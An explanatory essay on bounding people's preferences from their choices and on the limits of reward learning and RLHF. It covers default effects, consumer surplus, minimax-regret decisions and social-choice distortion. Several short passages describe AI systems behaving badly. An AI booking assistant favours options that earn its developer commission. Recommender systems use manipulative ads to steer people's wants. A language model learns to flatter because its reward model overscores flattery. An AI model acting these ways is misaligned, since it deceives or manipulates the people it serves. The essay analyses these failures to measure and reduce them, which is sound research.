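The fifth row compares similar employees with each other. Suppose half of the employees in the example are well paid and half are not. Among the well paid, 60% opt in and 10% opt out, while among the others, 20% opt in and 10% opt out. Of those who choose consistently, 60 out of 70 well-paid employees (86%) and 20 out of 30 of the others (67%) prefer enrolment. Applying these shares to everyone in each group gives an average of 76%.

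The last row assumes that changing the default takes effort, so people do it only if they care enough, and that the gains from enrolling follow a bell curve. In the example, 40% of people must gain more from enrolling than the effort of switching, and 10% must lose more than that effort. Under the bell curve, these two shares imply that 70% of people gain from enrolling. The estimate is lower because people with weak preferences are more evenly split than people with strong ones.

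The real plan was at a large American health care and insurance firm that switched to automatic enrolment in April 1998. Enrolment was 49% among employees hired before the change and 86% among those hired after it. Goldin and Reck compared groups of employees by pay, age, sex and race, and found that the groups that followed the default least were the keenest on enrolment. This supports the third row of the table and casts doubt on the fourth, which is based on the assumption that people who follow the default are no different from everyone else.

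The third assumption, that consistent choices are correct, is harder to check. Many young, low-paid employees at the firm stayed out of the plan under both policies. They may have been short-sighted, in which case the method treats a bias as a preference. But the employer's contributions became theirs only after two years, and the groups least likely to stay at the firm that long were also the least keen to enrol, so many of them may have had a good reason to stay out.

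Changing how easily the default sways people can provide better evidence. Suppose that a simpler form raises opt-in enrolment in our example from 40% to 45% and lowers automatic enrolment from 90% to 75%. If the form does not change anyone's preference, between 45% and 75% prefer enrolment. The share who choose consistently rises from 50% to 70%, and only 5 of the 20 added percentage points come from people who prefer enrolment. These data would rule out the estimates of 80% and 76%, which both assumed that employees who follow the default have much the same preferences as their colleagues.

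### Consumer surplus when shoppers make mistakes

Researchers can bound consumer surplus in a similar way. *Boundedly Rational Demand* (Kocourek, Steiner and Stewart, 2023) assumes only that no customer would do better by always buying or never buying, regardless of price. Customers may still misread prices, forget to check them or buy out of habit.

Suppose a cinema's price varies from day to day, with every price between $0 and $10 equally likely, and the share of people who buy falls in a straight line from everybody at $0 to nobody at $10. One customer buys whenever the price is $6 or less. Standard theory concludes that a ticket is worth exactly $6 to this customer. But the customer pays $3 on average and turns down tickets that cost $8 on average. If a ticket were worth less than $3, never buying would be better, and if it were worth more than $8, always buying would be better. A ticket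 could therefore be worth anything from $3 to $8 to this customer.

Applying the same reasoning to every customer gives an average surplus of between $0 and $2.50 per person per day, compared with $1.67 under the standard calculation. Kocourek and colleagues prove that no other way of dividing the sales among customers can produce a surplus above $2.50. The surplus can exceed the standard figure because, if people sometimes fail to buy tickets that are worth the price, tickets must be worth more to them than their purchases suggest. Mistakes still make people worse off, given what they value.

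The lower limit is always zero with data of this kind, because customers might value tickets at exactly what they pay on average. Data from a second setting, such as when the cinema announces a sale or starts to include booking fees in its prices, can raise the lower limit and reduce the upper one. If customers' tastes stay the same, their values must fit their behaviour in both settings.

### Options that people overlook

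A customer may also not buy a ticket because they never considered going to that cinema. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, prove that economists can often measure the effect of a price rise on welfare without knowing which options people considered. A customer who never considers a cinema behaves exactly like one who considers it but would not go at any price, and a price rise there harms neither of them. If people consider the same options before and after the price change, data on what share of people choose each option at enough prices and incomes determine the whole distribution of losses, as they do when customers consider every option.

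This condition is plausible in some markets. Bhattacharya and Martin cite evidence that Americans shopping for car insurance decide which companies to investigate before they see any quotes. But the result concerns only the cost of price changes. Purchases don't show how much people would gain from noticing an option they overlooked, because in the data it looks the same as one they disliked. A subsidy large enough to win over everyone who considered an option could at least reveal how many people overlook it, since anyone who still chose something else must have overlooked it.

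The result fails if price affects what people notice, as when online shoppers hide everything above a certain price. Patel studies customers who all value a product equally but ignore it once its price passes a personal limit. Suppose sales reach zero at $16 in the town whose cinemas sold 60 tickets at $6 and 40 at $10. If some customers would still notice tickets at any price, tickets must be worth $16 to everyone in this model. The 20 customers who stopped noticing tickets when the price rose therefore lost $10 each, the full benefit of buying a ticket worth $16 for $6. The 40 who still bought lost $4 each, so the total loss was $360. With attentive customers, the loss was between $160 and $240.

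Patel proves that if choices between buying a product and going without it fit a model of attentive customers with different tastes and quasilinear preferences, they also fit a model of customers with identical tastes and limited attention. He also shows that losses from a price rise are generally larger under limited attention. We therefore cannot tell from purchases alone which estimate of the losses is right. Bhattacharya and Martin show that this problem remains without the extreme assumption of identical tastes.

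If higher prices can only shorten the list of options that people consider, the usual formula gives the highest possible share of people whose loss is below a given amount. Subtracting the share of people whose lists become shorter gives a lower limit on that share. In one illustration, the end of American tax credits for electric cars raises the prices of two models by $3,750 and $7,500. If at most 10% of buyers stop considering a car as a result, at least 90% lose no more than $7,500. The others could lose any amount, because their choices give no evidence of how much they would have paid for a car they no longer consider. The average loss therefore has no upper limit unless we also assume a limit on how much a car can be worth to a buyer.

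### When someone else makes the choice

If people make mistakes, a planner might do better by choosing for them, but Manski and Sheshinski (2023) show in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* that this is hard to determine. Suppose treatment A would help 70% of patients and treatment B would help 50%. If patients choose for themselves, the share who get a treatment that helps could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. It is 100% if every patient would be helped by at least one treatment and picks one that works. It is 20% if only 20% of patients would be helped by both treatments, the smallest possible overlap, and everyone else picks the one that doesn't work for them. Prescribing A to everyone would help 70%, which could be much better or much worse than free choice.

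People also increasingly let AI agents shop, book and fill in forms for them. An agent's choices may reflect its own objective as well as the interests of the person it acts for, whom economists call the principal. Suppose an AI assistant books either A or B for each person, and its developer earns a commission on only one of the two. Which option earns the commission varies at random. The assistant books A for 75% of people when A earns the commission and for 45% when B does.

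This has the same structure as the pension example, with the commission in place of the default. If a commission never makes the assistant less likely to book an option, 45% of people get A either way, 25% get B either way, and 30% get whichever option pays a commission. If the assistant also chooses well for everyone whose booking does not depend on the commission, between 45% and 75% of people are better off with A. The other 30% of bookings depend on what the developer earns, so we cannot use them to infer what those principals want. If the assistant served its developer in every case, we could infer nothing about what any of the principals want from its bookings.

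When nobody can vary an agent's incentives, researchers could ask a random sample of principals to choose for themselves, with good information and plenty of time, and count how often the agent had chosen differently. Suppose an agent picked A for 60 people and B for 40. If every pick was right, the average advantage of A is between −0.4 and 0.6. If the checks show that the agent picked the worse option for at most 10 people, the range is −0.5 to 0.7. In general, errors in up to a share e of cases widen the range from 1 to 1 + 2e, as long as e is no larger than the smaller of the two options' shares of picks.

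Inferring what people want is harder when the system doing it can influence them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative advertisements, see them buy the product and conclude that they like it. But the purchases could also mean that people want the same things as before and the advertisements caused them to buy by mistake. If a system gives even a small probability to the explanation that people now like the product, it may expect to gain by steering people towards wants that are very easy to satisfy.

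Examining how an agent makes decisions can distinguish between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player called Alice stays in a hand against Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. If her decision procedure predicts from the cards that she will probably win, and she stays in for that reason, she wants the money. If it predicts from Bob's confidence that she will probably lose, and she stays in for that reason, she wants him to win. This inference works only if the parts of the procedure represent what they appear to represent. Inspecting an AI agent this way could reveal what the agent was trying to achieve, but its principal may have wanted something else.

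## How do the bounds limit the error of a learned reward function?

Most learning systems choose one reward function that fits their data and treat it as correct, rather than reporting a range such as −0.4 to 0.6. If other reward functions fit the same data equally well, the system may be wrong by up to the width of the range.

### Half the width of the range

Suppose that two reward functions would produce exactly the same data. Under one of them A's average advantage over B is v₁, and under the other it is v₂. An estimator calculates its answer, x, from the data alone, so it gives the same x whichever reward function is true. Its two possible errors satisfy

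|x − v₁| + |x − v₂| ≥ |v₁ − v₂|,

because going from v₁ to v₂ by way of x is never shorter than going directly. If the two errors add up to at least |v₁ − v₂|, the larger one must be at least half of that.

The limit is strictest when v₁ and v₂ are the sharp bounds, so no estimator can guarantee an error below half the distance between them. This includes estimators that pick x at random, because the inequality holds for every x and therefore also on average.

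The midpoint of the sharp bounds achieves this limit, because no value in the range is more than half the range's width away from it. In the vote between A and B, the midpoint is 0.1 and its error is at most 0.5. The standard reward model's estimate of 0.41 could be wrong by 0.81, since the true value might be −0.4. That estimate is still better if the Bradley–Terry assumptions are true. The midpoint is the safest guess for someone with no reason to trust those assumptions, but the argument doesn't show that 0.1 is more likely than any other value in the range.

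The same proof works for any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. *Partial Identification under Imperfect Measurement* (2026) applies the proof to the distribution of yes-or-no outcomes when some are missing. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error treats each missing outcome as equally likely to be yes or no.

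The midpoint is safest only if errors in both directions are equally bad, which depends on what the estimate is used for. If overestimating A's advantage did twice as much harm as underestimating it by the same amount, the safest estimate would be about −0.07.

### Feedback as constraints

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, built a general method on this idea. They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward function. If Alice prefers one route to another, the total reward along the first must be at least as high as along the second. If she demonstrates a task, her behaviour must score within a stated margin of the best possible score. The reward functions that satisfy every constraint form the identified set, which they call the feasible set.

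Suppose Alice drives along a road with balls, squares and triangles on it, and driving over each item is worth between 0 and 1 to her. We want to know how much she prefers a route with two balls to a route with a square and a triangle. With no feedback, the answer could be anything from −2 to 2. If she tells us that she likes balls at least as much as either squares or triangles, the range shrinks to between 0 and 2. If she adds that a square is worth 80% of a ball, it shrinks to between 0 and 1.2, and the half-width falls to 0.6.

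How much feedback is enough depends on its purpose. Alice's first two statements already show that she would not lose by taking the route with two balls, although they leave a wide range for how much she would gain. They do not show whether she would prefer one ball to a square and a triangle together. Lazzati and Metelli therefore give each use of a reward function its own loss:

- For estimating how much better one policy is than another, the loss is the distance between the estimate and the true difference.
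- For planning, it is regret, the reward lost by not following the best policy.
- For imitation, it is the gap between the imitator's total reward and the demonstrator's.

Their method then chooses the output with the lowest worst-case loss over the feasible set. They point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from this set, often determined by details of the fitting procedure, and don't estimate how much loss that choice could cause.

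### Finding the two extremes

The algorithm that Lazzati and Metelli developed, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another. For any reward function r, the difference in expected total reward is

Σ [d₁(s, a, h) − d₂(s, a, h)] · r(s, a, h),

where d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that each policy takes action a in situation s at step h. This sum is linear in r. The constraints are linear or convex, which means that any mixture of two permitted reward functions is also permitted. A computer can therefore find the highest and lowest values of the sum without getting stuck at a merely local extreme.

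Rob-ReL finds the lowest value by repeatedly adjusting the reward function in the direction that reduces the difference. It attaches a penalty to each constraint and raises that penalty while the reward function violates the constraint. A second search finds the highest value in the same way. The algorithm then reports the midpoint between the two values as its estimate and half the distance between them as its guaranteed maximum error.

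In practice the probabilities d₁ and d₂ have to come from samples of behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the error is at most

half-width + ε,

where ε is an allowance for sampling error and for stopping the search early. The data required grow with 1/ε², so halving the allowance takes about four times as much data. The proof also requires at least one reward function that satisfies every constraint with room to spare, and the less room there is, the more data the algorithm needs.

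One example applied the method to a simulated three-lane road. A ball was worth 0.7 to the simulated Alice, a square 0.1 and a triangle 0.2, but the algorithm did not have these values. It received one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of individual drives. It had to estimate how much Alice preferred always steering right to always steering left over five steps.

| Quantity | Value |
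|---|---|
| True difference | 0.39 |
| Lowest value consistent with the feedback | −0.62 |
| Highest value consistent with the feedback | 1.02 |
| Rob-ReL's estimate | 0.2 |
| Guaranteed error of that estimate | 0.82 |
| Possible error of an arbitrary consistent reward function | about 1.64 |

The actual error was only 0.19, but calculating it requires knowing Alice's true values. The last row describes the case where a system picks the reward function at one end of the range and the true one is at the other. The range also includes negative values, so six pieces of feedback were not enough to determine which policy Alice preferred. The simulation used exact probabilities, so sampling error did not contribute to this uncertainty.

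More feedback or a stronger assumption can reduce the guaranteed error. If we assume that a demonstrator drives perfectly instead of nearly perfectly, fewer reward functions fit the demonstration, and the half-width can only fall or stay the same. But if the demonstrator makes mistakes, the true reward function may no longer be in the set, in which case the guarantee fails. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how much error in such assumptions a method can tolerate.

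### When the answer is a whole reward function

Sometimes a developer wants the reward function itself, perhaps because its uses are not yet clear. The safest choice is then the Chebyshev centre of the identified set, the point that minimizes the greatest distance to any member of the set. For a single number, this is the midpoint between its bounds.

With more than one number, half the greatest distance between two candidates is still a lower limit on the worst-case error, but it may be out of reach. Suppose that three candidates are each a distance of 1 apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. The centre of the triangle is 0.58 from every corner, and no point does better. For a reward function made up of n numbers, a theorem that Heinrich Jung proved in 1901 limits the centre's worst-case error to

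√(n / (2(n + 1))) × the greatest distance between two candidates.

This factor is 0.5 when n = 1 and rises towards 0.71 as n grows. An arbitrary candidate may be wrong by the full distance, so using the centre cuts the worst-case error by between 29% and 50% compared with the worst choice of candidate.

The centre may itself be a reward function that the data rule out. Suppose we know only that a ball, a square and a triangle are each worth at most 1 and together worth at least 1. Each could then be worth anything from −1 to 1. The estimate that minimises the largest possible error in any of the three values is 0 for each, with an error of at most 1. But these estimates add up to 0, and we know the total is at least 1. In any estimate that fits the data, at least one item is worth a third or more. That item might really be worth −1, so the error could be 4/3 or more.

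Lazzati and Metelli give an equivalent example and say that, as far as they know, no earlier work on reward learning had looked for a reward function outside the feasible set. However, *Data Assimilation in Reduced Modeling* (2015) notes that with ordinary straight-line distance, the centre of a bounded, closed and convex set always lies inside it. The worst-case error of any reward function that fits the data is also at most twice the centre's, which limits how much accuracy a developer loses by insisting on one.

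### From error to regret

A large error in the estimate does not always lead to a bad decision. If A's advantage is known only to lie between 0 and 1, no estimate can guarantee an error below 0.5, but a planner who chooses A has no regret. The half-width limit does not apply to regret because regret is not a distance of the kind used in the proof.

Choosing a reward function arbitrarily can lead to an especially large loss. In this example, one candidate values A and B equally, so a system that picked it might choose B and could lose 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some cases the robust choice has no regret while an arbitrary choice has the greatest regret the problem allows.

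In the vote between A and B, choosing A could lose 0.4 and choosing B could lose 0.6. A planner who has to pick one should therefore pick A, and the sign of the midpoint gives the same choice. But the planner can reduce the expected loss by choosing at random between the two.

| Decision | Regret if A is better by 0.6 | Regret if B is better by 0.4 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
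| Choose B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Choose A with probability 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

This is the minimax-regret rule, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 and which keeps the highest possible expected regret as low as it can be. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, gives the general solution for two options. If A could be better by as much as U or worse by as much as L, the probability of choosing A should be U/(U + L). The worst-case expected regret is then

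U·L/(U + L).

In this example the probability equals A's share of the vote, so the planner could draw one of the 100 votes at random and follow it.

The 0.24 is an average over many draws. Each draw still selects either A or B, and the group loses 0.4 or 0.6 if that option is the wrong one. Randomising makes more sense when a planner can give different options to different people. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) describes a hypothetical school district where pupils complete an average of 2.7 years of high school. A new summer programme could raise or lower this average to anything between 0 and 4 years. The rule assigns 32.5% of pupils to the programme, and no policy could guarantee an average regret below 0.88 years.

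As the first pupils move through high school, the range of possible averages narrows. After one year it is 0.9 to 3.9 years, and the share of new pupils assigned to the programme rises to 40%. After four years the district knows that the average is 3.1 and enrols everyone. Random assignment limits the losses at first and produces the evidence that removes the uncertainty.

Some people object that treating identical people differently is unfair. Manski's most extreme case is a fatal disease with two possible treatments, only one of which works, and no time to find out which. Giving half the population each treatment guarantees that half survive. Giving everyone the same treatment ensures equal outcomes, but everyone may die. Manski thinks people can reasonably argue for either policy, and notes that societies already accept some unequal treatment by lottery, as in jury service and random tax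 audits.

A planner could instead put probabilities on the values in the range and maximise expected welfare. This would favour A if every value from −0.4 to 0.6 were equally likely. Another rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. If the welfare from the status quo is known, this rule keeps the status quo whenever the change might do harm, no matter how small the possible harm or how large the possible gain. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) proves that in a broad class of problems the choice under this rule does not depend on the data.

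### Adding sampling error

The calculations above assume that the planner knows the bounds exactly. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, solve a case where the midpoint is estimated from a sample. Let k be the half-width of the range between the bounds and σ the standard error of the estimated midpoint. If k is at most about 1.25σ, the minimax-regret rule is to follow the sign of the estimate, as if the range had no width. The planner doesn't need to randomise because sampling variation already makes the decision partly random. If k is larger, the planner should randomise when the estimate is close to zero.

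For our vote, k is 0.5. With 100 voters, σ is about 0.05, so the planner should randomise, choosing A with a probability of about 0.6. Even with only ten voters, 1.25σ would be about 0.19, which is still well below k.

Qiu and Stoye applied their result to a Colombian programme that subsidised college for poorer students with high enough ability scores. They asked whether the government should raise the minimum score. They estimated from data on students near the old cut-off that each student who lost eligibility would cost society about $6,400 on balance. For students further above the cut-off, the range of possible costs depends on how quickly the programme's effect can change with the score.

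When they assumed that the effect could change only slowly, every value in the range was a loss if the government raised the cut-off by 38 points, so the rule was to leave the cut-off alone. Under the loosest assumption they tried, the result could be anything from a loss of about $18,600 to a gain of about $5,900 per student, and the rule raised the cut-off with a probability of 24%. Their calculation treats the shape of the student population as known, and they acknowledge that it requires some leaps of faith.

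Minimax regret does not always give a unique answer when the bounds come from a sample. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that if the bounds are far enough apart, infinitely many rules have the lowest worst-case regret. All of these rules sometimes randomise, and they can recommend quite different policies for the same data. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest using the rule that randomises least often, since governments may find it hard to set policy by lottery.

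A compromise option can make randomising unnecessary. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, one candidate reward function gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0, the other reverses these values, and both give a third option, C, a value of 0.5. Tossing a coin between A and B has an expected regret of 0.5, while choosing C has a certain regret of 0.5. The best reward function to give a planning system therefore ranks C first, although neither candidate does.

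### Which ambiguities are harmless?

Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data the same, and which uses of the reward function they affect. For example, doubling all of one person's rewards does not change which policy is best for that person, but it matters when we add up welfare across people.

Adding a bonus that is later taken away is also harmless for planning. Suppose a household robot earns 10 points whenever it enters the kitchen and loses 10 whenever it leaves. The points cancel out over any trip that starts and ends outside the kitchen, so the best trip stays the same. The general version, called potential shaping, also allows for systems that give less weight to later rewards, and it leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. But anyone who read the reward function as a record of the household's values would wrongly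 conclude that the household wanted the robot in the kitchen.

A third kind of change is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that is clear half the time and blocked half the time, and demonstrations show that the shortcut is worth 5 points on average. A clear shortcut might be worth 10 and a blocked one 0, or both might be worth 5. The robot should behave the same way under either set of values.

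If the robot moves to a town where the shortcut is clear 60% of the time, the shortcut is worth 6 under the first reward function and still 5 under the second. A third reward function, which gives 1,005 points for a clear shortcut and −995 for a blocked one, also fits the original demonstrations, but it makes the shortcut worth 205 in the new town. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the odds of an action's outcomes change at all, a reward function that fits the old data can give that action any expected reward in the new environment.

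The problem is less severe if we can bound the possible rewards. If a clear or blocked shortcut must be worth between 0 and 10 points, its average value in the new town is between 4 and 6, so an estimate of 5 is wrong by at most 1. The problem disappears if the reward depends only on the situation and the action, and not on what happens next. Demonstrations from both towns would also help. If they showed that the shortcut is worth 5 in the old town and 6 in the new one, a clear shortcut would have to be worth 10 and a blocked one 0.

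The table applies these results to several kinds of data, assuming unlimited data and the right model of how people choose. The last column is for a new environment where the same events can happen but with different probabilities.

| Data | Changes that would leave the data the same | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? | Enough in the new environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of perfect behaviour | Any that keep the same actions best | Yes | No |
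| Demonstrations with random errors of a known form | Repaid bonuses, and shifts between an action's outcomes | Yes | No |
| Error-free comparisons | At least doubling, and often others that keep the same order | Not if outcomes are uncertain | No |
| Error-free comparisons of gambles | Repaid bonuses and doubling | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons of all stretches of behaviour, with Bradley–Terry errors and known β | None that affect possible events | Yes | Yes |

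If something can happen in the new environment that could not happen before, none of these sources is enough, because the old data contain no information about the reward for it.

Lazzati and Metelli argue that these yes-or-no answers can be too strict. Suppose one candidate reward function makes A better than B by 1, while another makes B better by 0.1. The best option depends on which candidate is correct, so the data fail the test. But choosing A loses at most 0.1 under either candidate, which may be good enough.

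### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually check a reward function by measuring its average error on data like its training data. A low average error does not guarantee low regret, because a system that maximises the reward may select the cases where the error is large.

Suppose 99.9% of the responses in a language model's training data are ordinary answers worth 0.5, which the reward function scores correctly. The other 0.1% are flattering answers worth −1, which it scores at 1. The reward function's average error is only 0.002, but a language model trained to get the highest score would always flatter, and its regret would be 1.5.

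More generally, if the average error is e and every kind of response makes up at least a share q of the data, choosing the highest-scoring kind has a regret of at most e/q. A small enough average error therefore guarantees low regret, but the error must be smaller when the rarest kind of response is rarer. If q is 0.001, the bound guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 only if the average error is at most 0.0001.

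Developers often penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The best policy under the usual penalty multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(score/T), where a lower temperature T means a weaker penalty. In our example, flattery rises from 0.1% of responses to 13% at T = 0.1 and to 96% at T = 0.05. The penalty delays the problem but doesn't correct the reward function. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates reward functions by the true reward of the resulting policy as well as by their prediction error on the original data.

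Experiments with language models show a similar gap. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared how accurately reward models ranked responses with how much each one improved a language model, as judged by a separate reward model used as the ground truth. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public set of test questions, was negatively correlated with improvement, so choosing a reward model by its score there led to high regret. Accuracy on prompts similar to those used in training was a much better guide.

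## How much average welfare can be lost when many people's comparisons are pooled?

Most reward models learn from comparisons made by many people. Developers usually pool these comparisons without recording who made which, and each person may contribute only one. Standard training treats disagreements between people as random errors. But if people want different things, the response that wins most often may not be the best on average, because pooled win rates only partly reflect how strongly the people on each side of a disagreement feel.

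### Win rates and average utility

Suppose many people compare responses A and B. Each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 5, and each person's utility difference lies between −1 and 1. Someone who prefers A by 1 picks A 99% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 0.1 picks A 38% of the time.

If A wins half of all comparisons, everyone may be indifferent. But the result would be the same if 20% of people preferred A by 1 and 80% preferred B by 0.1:

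0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 0.50.

In that population, A's average advantage is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12. If we swap the names of the responses, it is −0.12. In all three populations, the comparisons are distributed like fair coin tosses, so we can't tell the populations apart however many comparisons we collect.

Pooling can lower average welfare because the logistic curve flattens out as preferences get stronger. A preference of 1 is ten times as strong as a preference of 0.1, but it moves the choice probability only four times as far from 50% (49 percentage points against 12). Pooled win rates therefore give too little weight to people with strong preferences.

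For the vote between A and B, in which A got 60%, the table gives the sharp bounds on A's average advantage if each person has their own utilities and we know β.

| β | Lowest average advantage of A | Highest | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 5 | −0.05 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 10 | −0.19 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| No random errors | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

With β = 5, the lowest value occurs when 70% of people prefer A by 0.35 and 30% prefer B by 1. We could be sure that A was better on average only if it won more than about 63% of comparisons. With β = 1, the logistic curve is almost straight between −1 and 1, so the win rate nearly determines the average. Random errors help here because people make more of them when they care less, so the win rate partly reflects how strong their preferences are.

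These bounds hold only if β is the same for everyone, which amounts to assuming that welfare can be compared across people, with the consistency of their choices as the common unit.

### Why standard training ranks responses by Borda score

With more than two responses, the result also depends on which ones people compare. A response's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against responses drawn at random from the pool. Halpern and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda scores, given unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any reward to each response.

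Training raises a response's reward r(y) if the model predicts too few wins for it, and lowers the reward if the model predicts too many. It stops when the predicted and actual win rates match for every response y:

Borda(y) = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(z)])),

where z is a response drawn from the pool. The right-hand side rises with r(y) and has the same form for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Nothing in this argument requires people to share a ranking or to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

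Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that the same ranking results from direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They also show how the Borda ranking can go wrong. Suppose three equally large groups judge summaries of different lengths, with β = 1:

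| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons and so has the highest Borda score. Two groups slightly prefer it to the short summary, and their votes outweigh the one group that strongly prefers the short summary. The same happens with the long summary.

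In another of their examples, two equally large groups disagree about which of two responses is better, and a third response makes up 2% of the pool. When its share rises to 4%, the other two swap places in the ranking, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Unlimited data would not prevent the swap. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the make-up of the pool can depend largely on how developers happened to sample it.

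Shirali and colleagues also looked at a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from the answers. The Borda ranking put the third of the four answers first, although each group ranked it second or third. Ranking by average utility put "not at all likely" first. Changing the pool by a fifth changed the Borda winner. The utilities come from an assumed model of choice, so the example shows that the two rankings can differ on realistic data, but not that the average was measured correctly.

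### The smallest loss that any method can guarantee

Researchers in social choice measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A method with a distortion of 1 always picks the best option, while one with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half the best possible average utility.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated the distortion of methods for training language models. In their model, each person has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and makes Bradley–Terry errors with a common β. They proved that if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

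(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

even with unlimited data. This limit is about 1.1 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10.

The proof extends the tie between A and B to many responses. Suppose β is 5 and there are 100 responses. A fifth of people value response A at 1 and the other 99 at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. As before, A ties with every other response, and the others tie with each other because everyone is indifferent between them. Every comparison therefore looks like a coin toss, and would look the same if another response took A's place. A method can only guess, so it picks A once in 100 tries on average. A's average utility is 0.2 and each other response's is 0.08, so A's is about 2.46 times what the method achieves on average. This ratio approaches its limit of 2.5 as the number of responses grows and the majority's preference becomes weaker.

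The formula is the ratio of two slopes of the logistic curve. Very weak preferences change choice probabilities at the rate of the curve's slope at zero, which is β/4. A preference of 1 changes them at the curve's average slope between 0 and 1. For β = 5, these slopes are 1.25 and 0.49, and dividing the first by the second gives the limit.

A high ratio can come with a small loss, because near the limit every response is almost worthless to almost everyone. In this family of examples, the loss is largest, at about 0.21, when 42% of people value A at 1 and 58% value the others at 0.35, yet the ratio is then only 2. Ratios, unlike differences, also depend on where zero utility is set. If everyone gained an extra 0.5 from every response, averages of 0.2 and 0.08 would become 0.7 and 0.58. The ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.2, while the loss would stay at 0.12.

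If each person makes two or more comparisons, a method might be able to identify A because the people who pick it over one response also tend to pick it over others. But the limit still applies to any method that rarely selects a response when it loses head to head to every other response. This includes most sensible voting rules and the training methods discussed here. Gölz and colleagues show this by slightly raising the majority's utility for the other responses. A is still the best response, but it now narrowly loses to each of the others, so such a method rarely selects it.

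These limits are low compared with those for people who never make errors. In that setting, even the best randomized voting rule has a distortion that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, and the Borda rule's distortion has no limit. Gölz and colleagues suggest that β might be about 4.6, which would mean that in 1% of comparisons between the worst possible response and the best, people pick the worst. At that value, the limit is 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

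### How much worse is standard training?

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model trained without any other constraint always gives the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion is above the general limit for every β, but at most the square of that limit. They also proved that it is at least roughly β when β is large. For β = 5, their formulas give a distortion between 3.5 and 6.4.

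In the following example, again with β = 5, standard training can select the worst of three responses.

| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 16% | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 64% | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Response A beats response B in 50.3% of comparisons and beats response C in 58%, while C beats B in 50.9%. If the three responses are equally common in the pool, A has the highest Borda score. But if 95% of the pool consists of B and its paraphrases, the scores depend almost entirely on how often each response beats B. C then has the highest score, even though its average utility is less than a third of A's.

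The same result applies to public rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top model may be much less useful to the average user than another on the list. They are particularly concerned that the site compares new and highly ranked models more often than others. The bounds above assume that the two members of each pair are drawn independently, and when they are not, standard training can have unlimited distortion.

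### Nash learning

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a two-player game instead of using a reward function. Each player chooses a response, and a player's payoff depends on the share of people who prefer that response to the other player's. The trained model plays an equilibrium strategy, so no opponent can expect to beat it more than half the time. If one response beats every other head to head, the model always gives that response. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it chooses randomly among the three. Social choice theorists call this voting rule maximal lotteries.

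In the example above, Nash learning selects A no matter how common B is, because only the head-to-head results matter. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion never exceeds the general limit, so no method has a better worst-case guarantee. Their proof starts from a bound on the logistic curve. For β = 5, the probability that a person prefers x to y satisfies

P(x preferred to y) − 0.5 ≤ 1.25·u(x) − 0.493·u(y).

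Let x come from the Nash model and y from the model with the highest average utility. The Nash model wins at least half of these comparisons on average, so the left-hand side averages at least zero. It follows that

1.25 × (average utility of the Nash model) ≥ 0.493 × (highest average utility),

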